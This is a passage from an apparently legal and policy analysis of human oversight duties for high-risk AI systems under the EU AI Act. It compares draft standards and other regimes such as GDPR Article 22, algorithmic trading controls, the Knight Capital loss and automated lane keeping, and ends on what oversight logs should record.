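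Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure all three steps, but does not explicitly rank them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, contains almost the same steps and tells manufacturers to follow them "in the following order of priority". Article 9(5) has no such words, although its drafters had an obvious model to copy. The steps still have some order, since a provider cannot know which risks it "cannot eliminate" until it has tried to eliminate them through design. But Article 9(5) concerns risk reduction in general, and a provider might reduce a risk through better training data without building any oversight function.

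While the Act was still a draft, Laux (2023) concluded in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that it gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective and left developers' oversight obligations underdefined. The final text kept the choice between the two types of measure, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the text means.

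Article 14(3) does not forbid a provider from relying on deployer measures, but Article 9(5) obliges it to reduce risks by design where this is technically feasible. The most defensible reading is therefore that a provider needs a reason connected with the risk to leave a cheap and effective approval gate out of its software. One such reason might be that the gate would delay an urgent decision and cause more harm than it prevented. Saving development costs would not be enough, because the test in Article 9(5) is technical feasibility. The provider should record its reason in the assessment of oversight measures that Annex IV requires, where an authority can examine it.

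The dispute matters less for tasks that software cannot perform, such as judging whether a particular rejection is fair, because the provider has to leave these to people under any interpretation of the Act.

### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervision agency has published a practical guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of a pilot scheme for companies and authorities to try out the Act's requirements. It was last revised on 10 December 2025 and is not legally binding. The agency describes it as support for companies until harmonised standards are ready, and planned to update it once EU legislators had approved the Digital Omnibus.

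AESIA generally expects the provider to build a function and the deployer to use it. For example, the provider supplies an interface for staff to monitor the system and a mode that produces deliberate errors so that the deployer can test and train its overseers. Each organisation also needs a governance model consisting of an organisational structure, procedures, risk management, and training followed by an evaluation. The provider writes guidance on governance, and the deployer adapts it to its own organisation.

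In AESIA's scheme, the deployer decides how much autonomy the system has, and the provider builds the mechanisms for each level. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 14(3), which requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the sale and match them to the system's autonomy. The scheme makes more sense when a public authority commissions a system to its own specification. AESIA seems to have such cases in mind, since it describes providers as designing systems to the deployer's requirements. But an employer that buys finished CV-sorting software can choose only among the levels that the provider has built.

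AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many actions to approve. It is wary of putting a human on the loop, because an automatic decision can affect someone's fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse. In one of its two worked examples, software proposes an amount of financial aid for a family, and an official examines the case and sets the final amount. In the other, software proposes a dose for a patient with an insulin pump, and a doctor must validate or adjust the dose before the patient takes it. Whatever the level of autonomy, AESIA expects the system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation. It also expects the system to record what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did.

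This preference goes further than Article 14, which requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification. It also fits poorly with the guide's introduction, where AESIA repeats the 2019 expert group's view that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The family can probably wait a few days for an official, but a diabetic patient may not be able to wait for a doctor. In the insulin example, AESIA does not compare the harm of a late dose with the harm of a wrong one. A provider could follow the advice for decisions that can wait but have good reason to depart from it where delay is dangerous.

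The guide lists 32 documents: 20 for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. The first 24 cover other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and how staff can monitor them. The remaining eight deal with governance, the deliberate-error mode and the level of autonomy. They include:

- the deployer's explanation of whether it has a human in the loop or on the loop;
- the procedure that its staff follow at that level of autonomy;
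- the provider's manual on how to interrupt the system.

AESIA presents the list as help with producing the technical documentation that the Act requires, so a missing item would not in itself prove a breach. A complete set would not prove much about the quality of oversight either. Koulu's warning about an empty procedural shell applies to a company that files all 32 documents but never observes an overseer at work. The deliberate-error tests would provide the most informative evidence, because they show whether particular people notice particular mistakes.

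### Human involvement in the Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk. They are relevant to oversight because a provider might hope that having a powerful human reviewer would take its system out of the high-risk class.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) states that the nature and degree of human involvement may support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function and does not materially influence the decision. A provider could take this to mean that its software is exempt if the reviewer has real power to overturn the output.

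In the European Commission draft's chapter on Annex III uses, human involvement may count only as evidence that the system's task is narrow and procedural, is preparatory, or improves work a person has already completed. The exemption therefore depends on what the system contributes. Software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions may be doing preparatory work, but software that recommends refusing a particular claim is not, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation decisive in the assessment. Under the draft's general rules on human involvement and exemptions, the official's power to reject the recommendation is not a ground for exempting the software.

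Human review has a more direct role in the exemption for systems that compare completed human decisions with earlier patterns. Such a system might flag a benefits decision that differs from past decisions in similar cases. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without "proper human review". According to the draft, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider the elements of the original assessment together with the system's result. The system should also provide information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. This passage indicates what the Commission may regard as a genuine review, and a confirmation box with no reasons beside it would fall well short of that. However, the passage interprets an exemption, not Article 14.

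A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The draft encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. Authorities that disagree with the provider's reasoning can order it to comply with the high-risk requirements, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements.

The draft classification guidelines do not explain how to satisfy Article 14, but the Commission has promised further guidelines for that purpose. A work plan reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* scheduled two relevant sets for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither appears to have been published by early October 2026. The classification guidelines were still a draft after their consultation, which was scheduled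 to end on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

### The draft standard on human oversight

More detail should come from a European standard on human oversight, drafted as prEN 18229-3 by a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations. Human oversight now has its own part of the standard, but in December 2025 AESIA still listed it under another draft, prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

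The German standards body DIN published the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Its contents list shows a more detailed structure than that of Article 14. The main chapter begins with risk management and has sections on how quickly a person must be able to react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

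The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Judging by their names, all three are closer to Baum and Laux's view of oversight as corrective than to the arrangement AESIA prefers, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. If the finished clauses match their titles, a provider that follows the Spanish guide and one that follows the standard could design the same aid software quite differently.

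A separate section covers measures that the deployer implements, with headings on the conditions for such measures and "limitations on residual risk". This suggests that the committee wants to limit the risk that providers can leave to deployers, which would bring the standard closer to the reading of the Act that favours built-in measures. The headings alone do not show how strict the limits are.

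Other sections treat the ability to disregard an output separately from the abilities to override and reverse it, and another covers the transition to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the list includes "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. These headings appear to describe a two-person check that the software enforces, although a standing order could also satisfy Article 14(5).

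The draft has no legal effect under the Act yet. It will become a harmonised standard that gives rise to a presumption of conformity under Article 40 only after the committee considers the comments, the standards organisations approve a final version, and the Commission cites that version in the EU's Official Journal. An authority would then have to presume that a provider following the standard meets Article 14, unless it had evidence to show otherwise.

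The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to the draft is meant to show how the standard's clauses correspond to the Act. It also concerns only the requirements for the system itself, so an employer cannot use the provider's compliance to prove that its own recruiters are competent or have enough authority. Following the standard will be voluntary, but a provider that meets Article 14 in another way will have to justify its solution without the presumption.

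### Who checks compliance

For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider checks its own system. Under Article 43, the developer of CV-sorting software can carry out an internal assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU product rules. No outside body needs to examine the approval gate or read the instructions before the software goes on sale.

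Biometric systems face stricter rules. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may assess its own system. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, a notified body must assess the system. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such checks. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

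Products under Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The maker of a surgical robot would therefore show the robot's oversight functions to the notified body that examines the device.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever makes it. Deployers do not have to pass an equivalent check before they begin using a system. An authority is likely to learn of an untrained or powerless overseer only through an inspection, a complaint or an incident. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small and medium-sized companies.

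Under the enforcement system, design-level oversight thus gets more scrutiny before use than procedural oversight, which gets almost none until the AI system is running. For software such as CV-sorting tools, however, most of the scrutiny before use comes from the company that wants to sell the product.

### Liability for a missing oversight function

The AI Act does not itself provide compensation for people harmed by a system, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, partly does. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

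Suppose a surgeon sees a robot begin to cut in the wrong place but cannot stop it, because the manufacturer provided no usable stop function. The injured patient could argue that the robot is defective because people are entitled to expect such a function. A court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices in August 2028, a missing stop function would be a strong basis for this presumption. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption, and the patient would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, although the directive eases that burden in some cases.

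A manufacturer would gain little by replacing the stop function with a warning to supervise the robot closely because, according to the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Here, liability law gives providers an incentive to build oversight into the system, even if Article 14(3) allows them to leave it to the deployer.

The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability to the patient by showing that the surgeon was inattentive. If a defect and a third party's mistake both contribute to the damage, the manufacturer is liable to the injured person for all of it, but may seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. This rule offers some protection against Elish's moral crumple zone, at least in claims for compensation, because blaming the overseer does not free the company that designed the overseer's task from liability.

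The directive gives a rejected job applicant much less protection. It covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. An applicant wrongly rejected because the software had no approval gate would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or national liability rules.

Claims against a deployer for poor procedural oversight also depend mainly on national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient who blames the hospital for assigning an untrained surgeon would usually have to prove negligence. But if the hospital had disabled the robot's stop function without the manufacturer's involvement, it could count as the manufacturer of a substantially modified product and be liable without proof of fault.

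## How other laws divide design from procedure

Several other laws require human oversight of automated systems. Rules on data protection and government decisions mostly require people to take part in a decision or review it afterwards, which is largely procedural oversight. Rules on algorithmic trading and automated driving also specify functions the system must have, sometimes with time limits in seconds.

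### Credit scores and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

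Article 22 of the GDPR does not require any particular software function. A bank could comply by having an employee decide each loan application, or by assigning staff to reconsider automated refusals when an exception applies. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could also try to avoid it by placing an employee at the end of an automated process and claiming that the employee makes the decision. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes such avoidance as a long-standing concern.

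The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed part of this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. The court had to decide whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision, even though a lender decides whether to grant the loan.

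The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, according to Michalsons, a law firm that reproduces the ruling. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that both the agency and the lender must then comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The court sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

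After SCHUFA, a credit score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR even if a loan officer has the formal power to disregard it. The test is how heavily the lender relies on the score, which an assessor would have to establish from records of past decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, although the judgment concerned only credit scoring. The ruling also makes human review difficult in practice, because the credit agency's staff can check the data behind a score but may know little about the loan applicant's circumstances.

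### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. An official guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists most of the Act's key data protection provisions as in force by February 2026.

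The Act made it harder to count a routine click as human involvement, but it also lets organisations make many more significant decisions entirely by computer, provided that they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. An employer that finds its recruiters merely confirm the software's rejections could therefore remove the recruiters from the initial decision and offer rejected applicants a review instead. The employer would be more honest about its process, but people might look at fewer applications.

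*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review during a decision can determine whether the decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require review. LOTI advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. An interface can help with all three, but they depend mainly on the reviewer and the time the organisation allows.

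The Act does not set a minimum review time or a required rate of disagreement with the software. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for further legislation defining "meaningful" and notes that the UK's data protection regulator intended to publish updated guidance in spring 2026.

### Federal agencies in Canada and the United States

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments' systems that make or support administrative decisions, whether or not those decisions are solely automated. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a person at that stage.

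The department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Under the 2024 version of the directive, systems at levels 1 and 2 may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at level 2 or above also need peer review.

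The directive also includes a small design requirement that departments ensure the system allows human intervention when appropriate. It does not specify whether this means an approval gate, an editable field or something else. The directive's main advantage over the SCHUFA test is that a department can work out before launch whether a person must decide. However, an official who makes every final decision can still follow the software's recommendation without thinking.

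In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs US federal agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academia. That work led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which shaped the Biden memorandum.

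The minimum practices are mostly procedural. According to National Law Review, agencies must test systems before deployment, assess their impact, train staff for oversight and offer remedies or appeals. They must also pause or stop high-impact uses that do not comply. OMB separately requires a plan for discontinuing a system that does not perform at an appropriate level. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, written for healthcare agencies, also lists fail-safe mechanisms to reduce the risk of significant harm. A fail-safe is a design measure, but each agency must decide which failures should trigger it and what the system should do next.

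Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026. They can waive the minimum practices if they report the waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly. The Canadian directive and the American memorandum bind government departments, but neither creates a design duty for every company that sells AI.

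### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law applies to private companies. Eichen reports in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules for "high-impact" AI cover uses such as assessing school students, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

English summaries describe the oversight duty differently. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) refers to "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision", which suggests that a company must build something. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists a duty to ensure "human management and supervision", which a company might meet by appointing staff. Neither specifies a function or response time. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports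 that a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the law took effect, and these may give more detail.

### Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer determines features of an order such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade this way to have several functions:

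- **Kill function:** the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which it is connected.
- **Pre-trade limits:** the system blocks or cancels orders outside set price ranges and prevents orders of excessive value or volume. It also limits the number of messages sent to a venue.
- **Repetition limit:** after a strategy has run a set number of times, the system disables it until a designated employee re-enables it.
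- **Real-time alerts:** the monitoring system generates an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

The regulation fixes the time for alerts, but firms choose their own price ranges, maximum order sizes and repetition limits. The regulation also specifies what people must do. While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and a risk control function independent of the trader must monitor them in real time. The firm may submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it.

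The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, gives non-binding guidance on these limits. It distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings that traders can override, from hard blocks, which they cannot override. A trader must not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms must have hard blocks, so a dismissible warning like the confirmation box in recruitment software would not be enough. ESMA also considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm has determined some part of an order, even when a trader authorises each order.

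Unlike the AI Act, these rules make the firm that uses the system responsible for both design and procedure. An investment firm that buys trading software remains fully responsible for meeting the requirements and must be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent.

### The Knight Capital loss

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

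Knight had just installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted completed trades so that it could stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting the function. When the new service began, a signal meant for the new code activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market for customer orders it had already filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the system traded more than 397 million shares.

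Senior staff at Knight saw large positions accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The monitoring tool did not generate alerts or display the limits, and its reports lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While the system was still trading, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

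Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading almost at once. Even an alert after five seconds would have arrived when the positions were around $12 million.

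Knight lacked controls much like those in the EU regulation. A repetition limit could have disabled the old function, and real-time alerts could have shown staff which activity was abnormal. A kill function would have let them cancel outstanding orders without first finding the faulty code, although they would also have had to stop the system from sending new ones. ESMA now expects firms to check the combined size of the small orders against the customer's original order to prevent loops in the algorithm.

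However, the case does not show that legally requiring controls is enough, because a US rule already required brokers to have controls to prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance review had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if this part of the system malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

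Better procedures could also have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The EU regulation requires firms to have a policy for using the kill function and to test their arrangements for dealing with disruption annually.

### Automated lane keeping

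UN Regulation No. 157 sets technical requirements for approving cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's continuous attention. When it entered into force in January 2021, it limited the systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The systems may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

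The driver must remain available to take over, and the manufacturer must build a system that checks this. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover demand. It must also check for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without an appropriate response, the car must issue a takeover demand.

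The car must intensify a takeover demand within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, usually in its lane. It may begin this manoeuvre immediately if a severe fault occurs, and it must respond to an imminent collision without waiting for the driver.

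Uber relied on a written rule to keep its operators in Tempe watching the road, whereas a car approved under Regulation No. 157 must itself react to an unavailable driver. Availability is a weaker condition than attention, since a driver who is blinking while watching a film may count as available. The takeover period therefore has to give the driver time to understand the traffic. The regulation reduces this problem by requiring the car to suspend entertainment on its built-in displays when it tells the driver to take over, but it cannot ensure that the driver then makes the right decision.

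### What functional rules can specify

The table compares the main oversight requirements of each rule.

| Rule | What the system must have | What people or organisations must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No specified function | Avoid solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies |
| UK data protection law | No specified function | Provide safeguards when human involvement is not meaningful |
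| Canada's directive | A way for people to intervene | Assess the impact and have a person make the final decision at levels 3 and 4 |
| US memorandum | A fail-safe chosen by the agency | Train staff, offer appeals and stop non-compliant uses |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Possibly a mechanism for intervention | Manage and supervise high-impact AI |
| EU trading regulation | Kill function, order limits and alerts within five seconds | Monitor trading, authorise exceptions and test arrangements annually |
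| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver monitoring, takeover demands and an automatic stop | Remain available and take over when the car demands it |

The trading and driving rules can be more exact than the AI Act because their drafters knew many of the hazards, such as an order that is far too large, a strategy that repeats itself, or a driver who falls asleep. The Act covers recruitment software, surgical robots and border control systems, whose failures have little in common, so it leaves each provider to identify the risks.

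With a known hazard, regulators also have an event to start timing from. An inspector can create an abnormal trade and check whether an alert appears within five seconds, or unfasten a seat belt and time the car's response. It is much harder to choose a starting point for an unfair rejection, because each rejection may look reasonable until someone compares hundreds of them. A law could require recruiters to spend at least a minute on each application, but this would not prove that they had considered it properly.

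The safe condition is also clearer for trading systems and automated cars. Cancelling unexecuted orders stops them from causing further trades, and a stationary car is usually safer than one travelling without an available driver. However, a trading firm may still hold losing positions, and other vehicles may hit a car that has stopped on a motorway. The trading regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down their systems without creating disorderly markets. Stopping software that decides benefit claims may prevent wrongful refusals but also leave eligible families without money, so a general law cannot name one safe condition for all these systems.

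### The limits of functional rules

One objection to such specific rules is that they age quickly. The speed limit for automated lane keeping rose from 60 to 130 km/h within about two years. At the new limit, a car that does not slow down covers about 360 metres during a ten-second takeover period, up from about 170 metres at the old one.

ESMA notes that the trading rules, in both the delegated regulation and the directive behind it, do not specifically address AI. It warns that a series of small adjustments to an algorithm could add up to a material change that the firm has never tested. Its guidance therefore treats retraining a machine-learning component as a possible reason to test again.

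Some functional rules go out of date more slowly than others. A limit on order size works whether a simple formula or a neural network produced the order, because it applies to the output. A test designed around one kind of algorithm may lose its value when a firm adopts another. Lawmakers can make functional rules last longer by regulating outputs where possible and putting details in technical standards that are easier to revise than legislation.

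The other objection is more serious for the AI Act, because functional rules can miss harms to people's rights. A trading limit can detect an order that is too large, but no equivalent limit can detect that a credit score relies on an unfair assumption. A lender's system could stay within every technical limit and still refuse someone credit unlawfully. Article 22 lets some of these people explain their circumstances and challenge the result, even when nobody anticipated the error.

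Regulators could still borrow functions from trading for the measurable parts of a decision process. Recruitment software could suspend automatic rejections after a set number, or when the rejection rate suddenly rises, until an authorised recruiter investigates. This would limit the damage from a fault like Knight's, in which software rapidly repeats the same error. However, an unfair pattern present from the start might never trigger the block.

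## What a monitoring system must record and show

Article 14(4) requires a provider to enable overseers to "duly monitor" a high-risk system's operation and to detect and address anomalies. It does not specify what information they need or how quickly they must have it. The provider therefore has to decide which events the system records, which warning signs it calculates from them, and when it alerts someone. The deployer needs enough staff to deal with the alerts.

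Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong and intervene once they have enough evidence. Overseers can fail because a cue never reaches them, because they do not notice it, or because they misread it. Knight Capital's staff, for example, received the cue in 97 emails but did not act on it.

Suppose a public authority uses software like the family aid system in AESIA's guide, but lets the software decide most applications alone. The software holds an application for an official only when a warning sign appears. The authority and all figures about it are invented.

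### What to record for each decision

The authority needs a record from which it can reconstruct what the software received, what it proposed, what an official did about it and what happened afterwards. The entries for one application might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Application 48213, as it stood at 10:02 on 3 March | Find the exact data the software used |
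| Model version | 4.2 | Trace errors to an update |
| Output | Refuse | Compare the proposal with the final decision |
| Confidence | 71% | Check whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Alert | Stated income differs from tax record | Learn which alerts find real errors |
| Overseer's action and reason | Official 17 overrode the refusal because the tax record was out of date | Find the cause of the disagreement |
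| Final decision | Grant €320 a month | Establish what the family received |
| Later outcome | An audit in September confirmed the grant | Learn whether the final decision was right |

The log stores an input reference to the application instead of a copy, which keeps most personal data out of the log. The reference must lead to the data as they were when the software used them. If the family corrects its income a week later and the reference opens only the corrected form, nobody can tell whether the software made a mistake or received a wrong figure.

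The model version matters because providers update their software. If wrongful refusals rise on the day version 4.2 replaces version 4.1, the provider can start by investigating the update. Without the version number, the provider might attribute the rise to a change in the applicants.

The log should keep the proposal and the final decision as separate entries, even when they are identical. If the software overwrites its proposal whenever an official changes it, the authority can't count overrides, identify officials who never make any, or show a court how heavily it relies on the software. How heavily lenders relied on a score was the central question in the SCHUFA case. If the log keeps only the proposals, the authority can study the software but can't tell from the log which families received money.

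An override may reflect the official's mistake rather than the software's. The official's reason and the later outcome can help to show which. An out-of-date tax record is a problem with a data source, a misapplied rule is a problem with the software, and special hardship may call for a judgement outside the software's task. Reasons chosen from a short list are easy to count, and a comment box lets officials describe problems that nobody foresaw.

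### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The German electrical engineering association VDE, in *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), lists three purposes that the logs must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after the sale, as Article 72 requires;
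- helping the deployer to monitor its operation, as Article 26 requires.

Article 12 does not specify which events most systems must record. The provider of the aid software must work this out from the purposes the article lists and its own risk analysis. The article does not mention overrides, but a deployer probably could not monitor the system properly without a record of them.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. According to VDE, these systems must record at least:

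- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5).

The list omits what each of the two officers concluded and whether the second saw the first one's answer. An inspector would need to know both to establish that the officers verified a match separately.

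Article 12 is a design duty because it concerns what the system can record. It does not require anyone to read the logs. That task falls mainly under the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards explain how to carry out Article 12. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, belongs to the same series as the draft on human oversight that DIN published. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging in general and is not specific to EU law.

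#### prEN 18229-1

In connection with Article 12, prEN 18229-1 defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The aid software's logs must therefore include the model version and the type of application.

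The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. This is useful for oversight because some of the most important failures do not appear in an ordinary log. If an official never opens a flagged application, for example, there is no click or override to record. The software can record the omission only if its designers have specified a deadline for the review, say three days.

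The provider must also match traceability to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the draft requires the deployer or provider to retain logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than the Act's minimum of six months. A family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal might not challenge the decision until a year later. By then, an authority that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence.

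Other sections cover events that help deployers monitor the system and the need to keep reassessing which events to log. A separate section covers the people involved in reviewing matches from biometric systems.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the international draft circulated for a vote in November 2025, groups the triggers for logging into three categories. They can come from the system's operation (such as a software error or an unusual input), automated monitoring (including checks for bias and drift), or human oversight.

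A log entry can contain a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event type, so an override can be logged under its own code rather than as general activity. It also allows people to create entries by hand, such as a note on an unusual case.

The provider's technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, specify how the system interacts with human controllers, and explain how it handles failures such as running out of memory for logs. The provider of the aid software must therefore decide whether the software may keep refusing applications when it cannot log the refusals. Holding decisions until logging resumes would better protect accountability, but it could delay payments to families who need them.

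VDE's summary of the draft suggests that much of the required information concerns technical errors. It includes error codes, their severity, failed operations, recovery attempts and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A wrongful refusal may produce none of these, because the software can apply a bad rule without malfunctioning. To capture such a refusal, the provider would also have to log the proposal, the confidence score and the official's response.

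According to the draft's introduction, logging can slow a system down and adds cost and complexity, so more logging is not always better. The introduction also says that developers cannot fully know what is important to record until the system is running. A provider should therefore expect to revise its list of logged events after the first months of use.

#### Status

The two drafts are meant to work together. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, relates it to the AI Act and supports the presumption of conformity. In June 2026 he reported that both were still unfinished, with the international standard at its final draft and the European one at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote.

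A standards catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that may shorten the process by letting them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a provider may have to work with a first edition that has known but uncorrected weaknesses.

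Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of the quality management standard to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, about three months later. If the logging standard is on schedule and takes equally long, providers could rely on it from about September 2027. That would be three months before the Act's requirements apply to Annex III systems, which is too late to start designing a log.

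### Warning signs

A log contains the raw data for monitoring, but an official cannot read 10,000 entries a week. The software has to summarize them in a few measures that help the official decide where to look.

#### Input checks

The simplest measures check an application before the software decides on it. A form may lack a page, give a child's birth date in the future, or list monthly income in the annual income field. Other applications are complete but unlike anything in the test data, such as one from parents who share custody across two countries. The software can hold all of these for an official.

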